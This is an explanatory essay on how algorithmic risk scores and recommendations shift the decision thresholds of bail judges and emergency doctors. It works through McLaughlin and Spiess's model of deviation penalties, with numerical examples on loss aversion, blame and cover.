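# How algorithmic risk scores change the preferences of judges and doctors

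## The decision, the score and the two ways advice can work

An algorithmic risk score uses records of past cases to estimate how likely a bad outcome is in the current one. Judges in American courts use these scores when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial, and doctors in hospitals use them when deciding whether a patient needs a test. In most of these settings, a person still makes the decision. The usual view is that the score improves decisions by giving the judge or doctor a better idea of the odds.

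A score can also change what the decision-maker is trying to avoid. Suppose a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm rated as high risk, and the defendant commits a new crime. The judge may face more criticism, or feel more self-reproach, than if no algorithm had been involved. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) named and formally modeled this effect in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*.

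### Two decisions with the same shape

In August 2018 a district judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, had to decide what to do with a man whom police had arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. As McKay recounts in *Who decides?* (2025), she could let him wait for his trial at home or make his release depend on money. She set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, so he spent the next 83 days in jail awaiting trial. Bail exists to bring defendants back to court and to protect the public, but a defendant can lose a job after even a few days in jail. Money bail differs slightly from detention, since some defendants pay and leave, but the judge has to weigh the same aims and harms in both cases.

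An emergency doctor whose patient has chest pain that is probably harmless can order a test for a heart attack or send the patient home. Testing takes time and money, and it can harm the patient. *Why clinicians overtest* (Lam, Pickles and colleagues, 2020), a review of 65 articles, lists misdiagnosis, false positives and a cascade of further investigations among the harms of unnecessary tests.

Detaining the defendant and ordering the test are the cautious choices, and each is the safe action in its case. Releasing the defendant, or sending the patient home untested, is the risky action, the one that goes wrong if the outcome is bad. (The names describe the decision-maker's exposure. For the defendant, jail is hardly safe.) A judge who detains someone who would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble makes a needless-caution error, and so does a doctor who tests a healthy patient.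 Releasing someone who then commits a crime, or sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, is a missed-danger error. Write c_I for the cost of needless caution and c_II for the cost of missed danger, and count correct decisions as costing nothing:

| | Outcome good | Outcome bad |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action (detain, test) | needless caution: c_I | 0 |
| Risky action (release, do not test) | 0 | missed danger: c_II |

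Let p be the probability of the bad outcome as the decision-maker sees it. The risky action does damage only if the outcome is bad, so its expected cost is p × c_II. The safe action is a mistake only if the outcome would have been good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_I. The two are equal when

p × c_II = (1 − p) × c_I

and solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

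The safe action has the lower expected cost when the risk is above the threshold, and the risky action does when it is below. If c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, the threshold is 0.25. For a defendant with a 20 per cent chance of misconduct, release has an expected cost of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and detention has one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the judge should release. At 30 per cent, the expected cost is 0.9 for release and 0.7 for detention, so the judge should detain. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. At three to one, a judge is indifferent between jailing and releasing four defendants whose risk is exactly 0.25, even though three of them, on average, would have done nothing wrong.

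Doctors know this rule as the threshold model, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. *How do physicians decide to treat* illustrates it with a sore throat, for which the doctor prescribes an antibiotic once a streptococcal infection is likely enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the harm. Pauker and Kassirer attach a value to all four cells of the table, including the correct decisions, since even detaining a dangerous defendant or treating a sick patient has drawbacks. The threshold is the probability at which the two options have equal expected value. It depends only on differences between the cell values, so setting the correct decisions to zero just fixes a baseline. In the medical version, c_I is the loss from treating a healthy patient instead of leaving them alone, and c_II is the loss from leaving a sick patient untreated instead of treating them.

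In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, these costs belong to the designer, who chooses what the algorithm shows. The judge or doctor starts out with the same costs, so p* is the benchmark for a good decision.

### Scores and recommendations

The threshold rule requires a probability, which is an estimate of fact, and a relative weight for the two errors, which is a matter of values. A risk score supplies only the probability. A recommendation names an action, so somebody must also have chosen the weight, openly or not. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls recommendations the result of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and points out that identical predictions are consistent with many different recommendations. For example, two counties could agree that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of misconduct and still recommend different actions.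 A county that considers missed danger three times as bad as needless caution has a threshold of 25 per cent and would recommend detention, while one that considers them equally bad has a threshold of 50 per cent and would recommend release.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool used in more than 40 American counties, visibly separates the two steps. It uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, failures to appear in court within the past two years, older failures to appear, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, explains that the tool uses four of these factors to estimate the likelihood of failure to appear in court, seven for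 a new arrest and five for a new violent arrest. Each factor adds points according to how strongly it predicts the outcome. The totals for failure to appear and new arrest become scores from 1 to 6, and the total for violence becomes a flag that is either present or absent.

A score of 4 is not a probability, and a county that adopts the tool does not know at first the success rate for each score among its own defendants. The advice comes from a separate instrument that local officials write, not from the scores themselves. In the version that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* sets out, a grid matches the two numerical scores to levels of release conditions, from none to close monitoring. The grid leaves out detention because the law governs who is eligible for it and the grid applies only after a judge has decided to release. Advancing Pretrial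 Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) also excludes financial conditions.

Dane County, Wisconsin, uses the same scores in a different policy. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the county's Decision-Making Framework as a fixed formula that combines the three scores with other considerations, such as the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance of misconduct. The formula produces a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise with no deposit. So a high score can lead to more frequent check-ins under one county's policy and a recommendation of cash bail under another's. Policy can also override the score. A person with no record who is charged with a serious violent crime will score very low on the PSA, but many jurisdictions recommend stricter conditions anyway.

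Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research avoids calling the output of its matrix a "recommendation" and prefers "presumptive" conditions, a starting point for a judge who may know more about the case. It is unclear whether a judge would notice the difference. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for unstated recommendations, since a doctor who sees a high risk score may read it as advice to test.

Albright places the possible arrangements on a spectrum with four settings:

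1. The decision-maker gets no information from an algorithm.
2. The decision-maker gets a prediction but no recommendation.
3. The decision-maker gets a prediction and a recommendation.
4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Much of the research examines whether an algorithm alone would do better than a judge alone. Other work compares judges who have an algorithm with judges who don't, without separating the effects of predictions and recommendations. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky isolates the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction that judges already had.

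Adding a recommendation to a risk score matters more in bail than in some other uses of scores. When an agency ranks homeless people by need, the supply of housing determines how many get a place, so the ranking is enough. No similar limit determines how many defendants a judge may detain, so a ranking by risk leaves that number open and a recommendation supplies it.

### Moving the belief or moving the threshold

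Advice can change a decision by changing p, the decision-maker's belief about the case, or by changing the threshold to which the decision-maker compares p. These two effects are easy to confuse because they can produce the same decision.

Two hypothetical judges, Adams and Brown, each put a defendant's chance of misconduct at 0.20. Both weigh a mistaken release three times as heavily as a needless detention, so their threshold for detaining is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and both would release. Then each receives a recommendation to detain. Judge Adams raises her estimate to 0.30, because the algorithm draws on thousands of past cases that she has never seen. That is above her threshold, so she detains. Judge Brown learns nothing from the recommendation, because he had already seen the score behind it and allowed for it. But he can picture the headline if he releases the defendant against the advice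 and misconduct follows, and he now weighs that error five times as heavily as a needless detention. His threshold drops to 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17, which is below his estimate of 0.20, so he detains too.

The court record shows the same decision from both judges. But if each judge's final estimate is accurate, then measured by the original costs, the same advice lowered the expected cost of Adams's decision from 0.9 to 0.7 and raised that of Brown's from 0.6 to 0.8.

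Brown's case is a pure example of recommendation dependence, but in a real hearing a judge may well do some of both. Recommendation dependence wastes private information, which is what the judge knows about the case and the algorithm does not. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judge in Dane County had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had work or family there. A judge whose threshold has dropped may believe all of this and still detain the defendant.

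The threshold can also rise. If a judge follows a recommendation to release and the defendant reoffends, some of the blame may fall on whoever wrote the recommendation. A judge who expects to share the blame has less to fear from releasing a defendant.

### Errors that come to light and errors that do not

Judge Brown imagined a headline about a released defendant, and it is hard to imagine one about a defendant who was detained unnecessarily. When a released defendant commits a crime, there is a victim, a police report and a judge's name on the order. But when a judge detains someone who would have behaved, nobody can show that it was a mistake, because the defendant never had the chance to offend. Albright builds this asymmetry into a model in which judges care about their reputations. McKay finds the same asymmetry in lending, where an applicant whom the bank turns down never gets the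 chance to repay.

The imbalance is slightly different in medicine. Unlike detention, a test gives an answer, so a doctor who tests a healthy patient will often learn that the patient was healthy. Hardly anyone counts such a test as an error, and the patient goes home reassured. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* notes that people in the field mainly think of diagnostic error as underdiagnosis. The closest match to the wrongly detained defendant is the overdiagnosed patient, in whom a test finds a real abnormality that would never have caused harm. Doctors treat it and the patient does well. According to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, nobody can tell at early diagnosis whether the condition was harmless. The hospital is much more likely to find out about a missed heart attack, because the patient may come back.

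Unequal visibility can shift a threshold even without an algorithm. If a judge feels only half the cost of a needless detention, because no one will hold it against him, his threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. Some evidence suggests that something similar happens among doctors. Lam and colleagues cite a study of 1,029 emergency physicians in which more than half set their threshold for testing well below the level supported by data on test accuracy and the risk of harm, because uncertainty made them uncomfortable. They also cite a survey of American emergency physicians in which 97 per cent of respondents said they ordered advanced imaging they thought unnecessary, for fear of litigation and of missing an unlikely diagnosis. That figure is self-reported, and several other studies in the review found that malpractice was not a major driver of testing. Still, if a decision-maker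 is already too cautious, advice to release, or not to test, could push the threshold back towards p*.

The gap in the record also makes it harder to build or evaluate a risk score. Data on how defendants behave after release exist only for those whom judges released, and medical test results exist only for patients whom doctors tested. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their colleagues with formalising this in 2017 as the selective labels problem. A model that learns from such data estimates the risk among people whom a human decision-maker has already selected, not among everyone who comes before the court. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) attributes the difficulty to the data coming from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve. Random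 assignment solves part of the problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that if chance determines which cases reach the judge with a recommendation, researchers can work out the difference between the error rates with and without the advice, though not either rate on its own.

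## How a recommendation moves the threshold

McLaughlin and Spiess treat the designer and the decision-maker as two players in a game. The designer wants good decisions but cannot make them, and can only choose what advice the decision-maker sees. The game has five steps:

1. The designer fixes a rule that turns the algorithm's information about a case into a recommendation. The decision-maker knows the rule.
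2. A case arrives. The human and the machine both see some facts about it, such as the charge and the defendant's age. Each also receives a private signal, which is information that the other lacks.
3. The algorithm applies the rule and shows the human a recommendation of either the safe or the risky action.
4. The human chooses an action, which need not be the recommended one.
5. The outcome turns out good or bad, and an error costs both players something.

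H is the human's private signal and M is the machine's. In a bail hearing, H might come from the police officer's account of the incident and M from patterns in thousands of old cases. The shared facts matter little for the argument, so the examples below leave them out.

The order matters because the decision-maker interprets a recommendation based on the rule that produced it. Advice to detain is strong evidence of danger if the rule gives it for one defendant in twenty, but weak evidence if the rule gives it for most defendants.

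Neither player loses anything from a correct decision. They disagree only about errors that go against the advice:

| Error | Designer's loss | Loss as the decision-maker perceives it |
|---|---|---|
| Needless caution after safe advice | c_I | c_I |
| Needless caution after risky advice | c_I | c_I + Delta_I |
| Missed danger after risky advice | c_II | c_II |
| Missed danger after safe advice | c_II | c_II + Delta_II |

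"Safe advice" means a recommendation of the safe action, and "risky advice" means a recommendation of the risky one. Delta_I and Delta_II are deviation penalties, the extra loss that the decision-maker attaches to an error made by going against the recommendation, whether from blame, an audit or self-reproach. A judge who releases a defendant against advice to detain incurs Delta_II only if the defendant then offends.

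### One threshold becomes two

Let p again be the probability of the bad outcome as the decision-maker sees it, now with the advice taken into account. After safe advice, the risky action has a perceived expected cost of p × (c_II + Delta_II), and the safe action still costs (1 − p) × c_I. The two are equal when

p × (c_II + Delta_II) = (1 − p) × c_I

which gives the threshold after safe advice:

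p_safe = c_I / (c_I + c_II + Delta_II)

After risky advice, the penalty falls on the other error. The risky action costs p × c_II and the safe action costs (1 − p) × (c_I + Delta_I), so the threshold is

p_risky = (c_I + Delta_I) / (c_I + c_II + Delta_I)

When both penalties are zero, the two formulas reduce to p*. A positive Delta_II moves p_safe from p* towards 0, and a positive Delta_I moves p_risky from p* towards 1.

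Judge Brown, who came to weigh a mistaken release at 5 instead of 3, had a Delta_II of 2 and a threshold of 1/6. If both penalties are 4, with c_I = 1 and c_II = 3 as before, p_safe is 1/8 and p_risky is 5/8. After advice to detain, the judge detains anyone whose risk is above 12.5 per cent. After advice to release, she releases anyone whose risk is no higher than 62.5 per cent. For defendants between those two thresholds, the recommendation alone determines her decision. If she hears advice to release a defendant and still puts his risk at 50 per cent, she releases him, even though by the original costs release has an expected cost of 1.5 and detention one of 0.5.

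The model has no separate term for cover, the blame that a judge escapes by following the algorithm's advice. It can still describe her choices, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two perceived costs. Suppose that advice to release lowers the cost of a mistaken release from 3 to 1.5, while the cost of needless detention stays at 1. The threshold becomes 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. Adding a penalty of Delta_I = 1 to needless detention instead gives 2/(2 + 3), which is also 0.4, so the judge would decide every case the same way under either change.

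McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat charge, d, for any departure from the advice, whether or not it leads to an error. A hospital might impose one by requiring extra paperwork. The threshold after safe advice is then (c_I − d)/(c_I + c_II), or zero if d is larger than c_I. A charge of 0.5 gives 0.125, the same threshold as a Delta_II of 4. The two differ when the decision-maker is certain of the outcome. A judge who knows that a defendant is harmless expects no penalty for an error, so she will release him however large Delta_II is. A flat charge above 1 would still lead her to detain him, because it exceeds the loss she assigns to a needless detention.

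The threshold can also move when the algorithm shows only a score. In one version of the model, the penalty applies whenever the decision-maker makes an error by departing from the action that the score alone would justify. In another, the penalty grows with the score. Suppose that the penalty for missed danger is 4 times the score and that there is no penalty for needless caution. A score of 0.3 adds 1.2 to the loss from a missed danger and lowers the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.19. A score of 0.9 adds 3.6 and lowers it to about 0.13. A doctor with these preferences becomes more willing to test as the score rises, even if her estimate of the patient's risk stays the same.

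### A worked example with uniform signals

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the loss with an example. H and M are independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if H + M is at least 1. The human sees only H and the machine sees only M, though anyone who saw both would never make a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess leave the costs general, but the figures here use c_I = 1 and c_II = 3.

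When the human decides alone, H is the probability of a bad outcome. For example, if H is 0.3, the outcome is bad when M is at least 0.7, which has a probability of 0.3. The human takes the risky action when H is no higher than 0.25. That happens in a quarter of cases, with an average risk of 0.125, so missed dangers contribute 0.25 × 0.125 × 3, or about 0.094, to the expected loss. In the other three quarters, the human takes the safe action. The outcome would have been good in 37.5 per cent of those cases, which contributes 0.75 × 0.375 × 1, or about 0.281. The total expected loss is 0.375 per case.

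Now suppose the algorithm recommends the safe action if M is above 0.5 and the risky action otherwise. A human with H = 0.1 who receives safe advice knows that M is between 0.5 and 1. The outcome is bad if M is at least 0.9, which covers a fifth of that range, so the risk is 0.2. Safe advice doubles the human's estimate of the risk from H to 2H if H is below 0.5, and a bad outcome is certain if H is 0.5 or higher. After safe advice, the human takes the risky action only if 2H is at most 0.25, so H must be at most 0.125.

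Risky advice means that M is at most 0.5. If H is below 0.5, H + M cannot reach 1 and the outcome is certainly good. If H is above 0.5, the risk of a bad outcome is 2H − 1, which reaches 0.25 when H is 0.625. So the human's cutoff on H moves from 0.25 to either 0.125 or 0.625, depending on the advice, although her preferences have not changed. The expected loss falls by half, to 0.1875.

Adding a penalty of Delta_II = 4 lowers the threshold after safe advice from 0.25 to 0.125. The human then takes the risky action only if 2H is at most 0.125, so the cutoff on H falls to 0.0625. The designer's expected loss rises to 0.1953. As Delta_II grows without limit, the human stops taking the risky action after safe advice altogether, and the loss approaches 0.2188. The table also shows what happens when the penalty falls on needless caution and when it falls on both errors.

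| Situation | Cutoff on H after safe advice | Cutoff on H after risky advice | Designer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Advice, no penalties | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |
| Delta_II = 4 | 0.0625 | 0.625 | 0.1953 |
| Delta_II without limit | 0 | 0.625 | 0.2188 |
| Delta_I = 4 | 0.125 | 0.8125 | 0.2578 |
| Both without limit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A Delta_II of 4 more than doubles the perceived loss from a missed danger after safe advice, but it raises the designer's loss by only about 4 per cent because the cases it changes are close calls. When the risk is p, taking the safe action instead of the risky one adds (c_I + c_II) × (p* − p) to the designer's loss, which is 0.04 for a risk of 0.24 and 0.5 for a risk of 0.125. A small penalty changes only decisions about which the designer was nearly indifferent, while a larger one also changes decisions where the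 mistake is more serious.

A penalty of 4 on needless caution does much more damage because it makes the human take the risky action too often after risky advice, and the designer gives each resulting error a weight of 3.

When both penalties are very large, the human copies the machine, and her loss is 0.5, compared with 0.375 if she decided alone. A cutoff of 1/2 suits a human who combines the advice with what she already knows, but it is a poor rule when she only copies the advice, because it treats the two errors as equally bad.

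### More obedience and worse decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess prove the general pattern behind this example in two propositions. Proposition 1 is that, if the rule stays the same, a larger Delta_II makes the human follow safe advice at least as often as before, and a larger Delta_I does the same for risky advice. In the uniform example, the human follows safe advice 87.5 per cent of the time without a penalty and 93.75 per cent of the time when Delta_II is 4.

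The penalty does not affect what the human believes after seeing the advice, because that depends only on her signal and the rule. It only moves the threshold, always in favor of the recommended action. Some cases may therefore switch from disobedience to obedience, but none can switch the other way. The claim is "at least as often" rather than "more often" because there may be no cases between the old threshold and the new one.

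Proposition 1 also covers penalties that grow without limit. As they grow, the rate of errors made against the advice approaches zero, but departures from the advice need not become rare. A judge who releases a defendant against advice must believe that his risk is no higher than p_safe, so if her beliefs are accurate, at most that share of such releases can be errors. With costs of 1 and 3 and a Delta_II of 96, the share is at most 1 per cent. She still overrules the algorithm when she is sure, but follows it whenever she has a real doubt.

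By Proposition 2, the designer's loss never falls as either penalty rises. When safe advice leaves the human with a belief between p_safe and p*, the human plays safe because the risk is above p_safe, even though the risky action has the lower expected cost to the designer because the risk is below p*. The penalty changes only these decisions, so a larger penalty widens the band of affected cases without improving any decision outside it. After risky advice, the affected beliefs lie between p* and p_risky, and the human takes the risky action even though the safe one has the lower expected cost to the designer. This is over-adherence, because a belief inside the band no longer affects what the human does.

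The designer's loss depends on how many cases fall inside the band. If the human's signal and the advice together leave little doubt, most beliefs are close to 0 or 1, and even a large penalty changes few decisions. If the evidence is noisy, an error is likely whichever action the human takes, and avoiding the penalty can become her main reason for choosing an action.

### When advice is worse than none

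In the uniform example, when the only penalty is on missed danger, the designer is always better off with advice than without it. This is not guaranteed in general (Proposition 2, second part). An invented case shows how advice can do harm even when the algorithm is right more than half the time.

Suppose that half of all defendants would misbehave if released, and that both errors cost 1, so p* is 0.5. A judge reading the case on her own is right 90 per cent of the time. The machine is right 60 per cent of the time, and whether it errs has nothing to do with whether she does. Out of 100 cases, on average:

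| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 54 | 36 |
| Judge wrong | 6 | 4 |

The judge makes 10 errors on her own, for an expected loss of 0.10 per case. When she and the machine disagree, she is right 36 times out of 42. If she feels no penalty, she should always keep to her own reading, so the advice makes no difference.

Suppose the judge believes a defendant is harmless but the machine recommends detention. Taking the advice into account, she puts his risk at 1/7. Her threshold is 1/(2 + Delta_II), which falls below 1/7 when Delta_II exceeds 5, so she detains him. If she believes a defendant is dangerous but the machine recommends release, she puts his risk at 6/7. Her threshold is then (1 + Delta_I)/(2 + Delta_I), which rises above 6/7 when Delta_I exceeds 5, so she releases him. When both penalties exceed 5, she therefore always follows the machine's recommendation.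 She gives up 36 correct decisions to avoid 6 errors, and the expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

When she and the machine disagree, she follows it even though she knows it is probably wrong. To her, a one-in-seven chance of an error with a loss of more than 6 is worse than a six-in-seven chance of an error with a loss of 1. With both penalties at 6, her expected loss is 0.40 if she follows the machine and 0.46 if she overrules it whenever they disagree. By her own reckoning, she would be better off without the machine's recommendation, since her expected loss when she decided alone was 0.10.

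If the only penalty is for missed danger and it exceeds 5, the judge follows advice to detain but uses her own judgement when advised to release. The expected loss is then 0.25, still two and a half times the loss without the machine.

The designer cannot always fix this by choosing another rule. The judge's most reassuring evidence is that her reading and the algorithm's both point to a harmless defendant, yet both are wrong in 4 of 58 such cases, a risk of about 7 per cent. If Delta_II exceeds 12.5, her threshold after advice to detain falls below that risk, so she always follows such advice. Similarly, if Delta_I exceeds 12.5, she always follows advice to release. When both exceed 12.5, she follows every recommendation, whatever rule produced it, and no rule can achieve a loss below 0.40. This assumes that the algorithm must recommend either detention or release in every case.

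Without penalties, advice that the decision-maker correctly understands cannot raise her expected loss. She can always ignore it and decide as she would have alone, so the best way of using it must be at least as good as that. The mathematician David Blackwell proved more generally in 1951 that one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision problem if anyone who has the first could reproduce the second by discarding or scrambling part of it.

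The argument requires the decision problem to stay the same while the information changes. With a deviation penalty, the recommendation also changes the losses. Even if the judge disregards the information the recommendation gives about the defendant, her loss from a mistaken release is no longer 1.

Experiments find that people perform worse with algorithmic advice than one would hope. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that compared a human alone, an algorithm alone and a human with an algorithm, in which the human with the algorithm performed best in only 16. They also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in tasks that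 involved making a decision. These results fit the model but give it little specific support. A human with an algorithm can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than the human alone, and people who misjudge an algorithm's reliability would produce the same pattern without any penalty.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Proposition 2 assumes that the designer and the decision-maker agree about c_I and c_II. Without that agreement, a penalty can help a judge who starts out too cautious. McLaughlin and Spiess's 2024 paper drops this assumption. It lets the decision-maker's aims differ from the designer's, and describes her by what she would decide without advice and how she responds to advice.

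The designer in the main model also ignores the penalty itself. A court administration might reasonably count the blame its judges suffer as a real harm. The designer and the judge would then want the same decisions, but a recommendation could still leave both worse off. In the 90/60 example with penalties of 6, following the recommendation would be the best choice for both once the algorithm had made it, but both would have preferred no recommendation at all.

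A second assumption is that the human understands the rule. If the judge in the 90/60 example wrongly believed that the machine was right 95 per cent of the time, she would put the risk of a seemingly harmless defendant at about 68 per cent after advice to detain him. She would follow the advice, and the expected loss would be 0.40 even with no penalty. Subtler misreadings also increase the loss. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a decision-maker might take a recommendation to be the action that the machine would choose if it decided alone. In the uniform example, that machine would recommend caution whenever M was above 0.25. A human who assumed this cutoff when the true one was 0.5 would underestimate the risk after either recommendation. Her cutoffs on H would be 0.1875 and 0.8125, and the expected loss would be 0.2656 instead of 0.1875. This misreading does more harm than a penalty of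 Delta_II = 4, so a designer who saw only the poor results could easily blame the wrong cause.

Deviation penalties do harm only if the human also knows something useful that the advice does not reflect. If the accuracies in the invented case are swapped, so that the judge is right 60 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, the machine is right in six out of seven disagreements. The judge should then follow it even without a penalty, so adding a penalty of any size leaves the loss at 0.10.

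When the human already has all of the machine's information, however, a recommendation can move only the threshold, as with Judge Brown, who had already seen the score. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that, in their model, a designer who shows the full score should not add an explicit recommendation.

Finally, the model assumes that the human's private information is fixed, although a judge can ask the defence lawyer another question and a doctor can examine the patient again. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies a decision-maker who sees the advice first and then chooses how much effort to put into learning more. It evaluates her only by the quality of her decision, because an outside observer often cannot see her effort.

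The argument that advice can't hurt a judge applies to her decisions and effort taken together, so advice can benefit her overall even if she makes more errors. Suppose that either kind of error gives her a loss of 1, half of all defendants are dangerous, and she can discover the truth about any of them through effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3. Without advice, she investigates every case and makes no errors, because guessing would give her an expected loss of 0.5. If she then receives a recommendation that is right 75 per cent of the time, following it gives her an expected loss of only 0.25, so she stops investigating. Her expected loss per case, including effort, falls from 0.3 to 0.25, while her error rate rises from zero to 25 per cent.

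## Why an error against advice costs more

The results so far hold for any positive Delta_I and Delta_II, but they don't explain why a judge would feel these penalties at all. The reason affects how large each penalty is, whether there are penalties on both errors or only one, and whether they remain when nobody else knows what the algorithm recommended.

### Loss aversion

In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between uncertain results, people see each result as a gain or loss from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess take the reference point to be what would have happened if the decision-maker had followed the recommendation, and they multiply losses by a factor lambda, which is greater than 1.

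Suppose a judge receives advice to detain. If she follows it, she stays at the reference point whatever the defendant would have done. If she releases him and he offends, she is c_II worse off than if she had followed the advice, and she feels this as lambda × c_II. If she releases him and he behaves, she has avoided a needless detention and is c_I better off, which she feels at its ordinary size. Release is therefore worthwhile when

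p × lambda × c_II ≤ (1 − p) × c_I

and the threshold after safe advice is

p_safe = c_I / (c_I + lambda × c_II)

After advice to release, detention is the departure. The judge feels a needless detention as lambda × c_I and a justified one as a gain of c_II, so the threshold is

p_risky = (lambda × c_I) / (lambda × c_I + c_II)

These are the thresholds from the main model with particular penalties (Proposition 11):

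Delta_I = (lambda − 1) × c_I and Delta_II = (lambda − 1) × c_II

This holds in general because the weighted cost of an action equals its ordinary cost, minus the cost of the recommended action, plus a deviation penalty of (lambda − 1) times any loss relative to the recommended action. The judge's choice doesn't change the cost of the recommended action, so that term has no effect on her decision.

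With lambda = 2, c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, an error against advice adds a penalty of 1 for needless caution or 3 for missed danger. The threshold falls from 0.25 to 1/7 (0.143) after advice to detain and rises to 2/5 (0.40) after advice to release.

The larger penalty for the more serious error does not move the threshold further, although McLaughlin and Spiess take it as a reason to concentrate on missed danger. In odds, the original threshold is 1 to 3. Safe advice divides those odds by lambda, giving 1 to 6, and risky advice multiplies them by lambda, giving 2 to 3. Because lambda determines both shifts, a judge whose threshold falls to 0.143 after advice to detain should have a threshold of 0.40 after advice to release. Loss aversion alone could not explain a large shift after one kind of advice and none after the other.

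Researchers disagree about how general loss aversion is. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence does not show losses outweighing gains as a rule, and that inertia could explain many of the classic findings, such as people's reluctance to part with things they own. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with data from five samples and more than 17,000 people. They found loss aversion, but it was weaker among people with more knowledge and experience of what they were choosing. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues found an average lambda of just under 2 across 607 estimates from 150 articles. Much of this evidence comes from choices about money and consumer goods, and a judge who has held bail hearings for twenty years may well be less loss-averse than the average participant.

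Treating the algorithm's advice as the reference point is a separate assumption from loss aversion. An experienced judge might instead compare results with her own usual practice, in which case she could be loss-averse and still feel no deviation penalty.

### Regret and blame

In a 1986 paper, Kahneman and Dale Miller asked people to compare two drivers who had each been robbed by a hitchhiker they had picked up. Mr Jones almost never gave rides to hitchhikers, while Mr Smith often did. Nearly nine in ten respondents expected Jones, who had departed from his usual habit, to feel more regret. But about three quarters expected other people to be more critical of Smith, whose habit looked imprudent.

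Regret and the expectation of blame could each produce a deviation penalty, under different conditions. A judge who normally follows the algorithm can easily imagine having followed it again, so she will regret an error she made by departing from it. She will expect blame only if other people think that a careful judge follows the algorithm, and only if they find out that she did not.

The second condition can be included in a simple formula for blame. Let b be the extra blame for an error made against advice, and q the chance that both the error and the advice become known. The expected penalty is then q × b. Suppose b is 4 for either error. If half of the offences by defendants released against advice become known along with the advice, Delta_II is 2 and the threshold after advice to detain is 1/6, the same as Judge Brown's. If needless detentions never become known, q is zero for them,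 so Delta_I is zero and the threshold after advice to release stays at 0.25. Blame therefore predicts a shift mainly after advice to detain, whereas loss aversion predicts shifts after both kinds of advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess describe the same imbalance in hiring. A manager who hires someone against an algorithm's advice will struggle to explain the decision if the new employee does badly. If the manager turns down a good applicant, the firm never sees how well that person would have worked. They also suggest that judges can be blamed for outcomes even where the rules try to prevent it. The people who evaluate judges are supposed to assess only their reasoning, but they know how the case turned out, and this may affect their view of the reasoning.

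### A flat cost of departing

A flat cost for any departure from advice need not come from paperwork. A judge may just find it uncomfortable to reject a recommendation. If Gal and Rucker are right about inertia, that would have a similar effect. After risky advice, a flat cost d raises the threshold to

p_risky = (c_I + d) / (c_I + c_II)

or to 1 if d is larger than c_II. A d of 0.5, which lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.125 after advice to detain, raises it to 0.375 after advice to release. The two shifts are the same size in probability, whereas loss aversion changes the odds by the same factor.

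*Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) provides some evidence that people are reluctant to reject advice. Harvey and Fischer gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a judgement task, then stopped giving feedback and made advice available. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer attribute this to a reluctance to refuse help completely, but a novice's opinion may also have contained a little useful information.

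A flat cost above 1 would make a judge follow advice to detain a defendant she knows is harmless. The flat cost would have to exceed 3, the cost of a missed danger, to make her follow advice to release a defendant who is certain to offend.

McLaughlin and Spiess consider this kind of obedience less realistic in the settings they have in mind, except where a designer deliberately penalizes departures from the advice. But they also cite experiments by Banker and Khetani (2019) in which algorithmic recommendations led people to choose inferior options. This would be a case of knowingly following bad advice only if the participants noticed that the options were inferior. If they trusted the algorithm and did not check, they were mistaken, and their choices can be explained without a flat penalty for departing from the advice.

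### Cover

A recommendation can also make an error cheaper. If k is the amount of cover that a judge gets from following advice to release, a missed danger costs her only c_II − k, and her threshold after such advice is

p_risky = c_I / (c_I + c_II − k)

With k = 1.5, this is the threshold of 0.40 from the earlier example of cover.

McLaughlin and Spiess mention in their introduction that a doctor may feel more justified in taking a risk when the algorithm agrees, although their model has no term for cover. The penalty for needless caution that leads to the same choices is

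Delta_I = c_I × k / (c_II − k)

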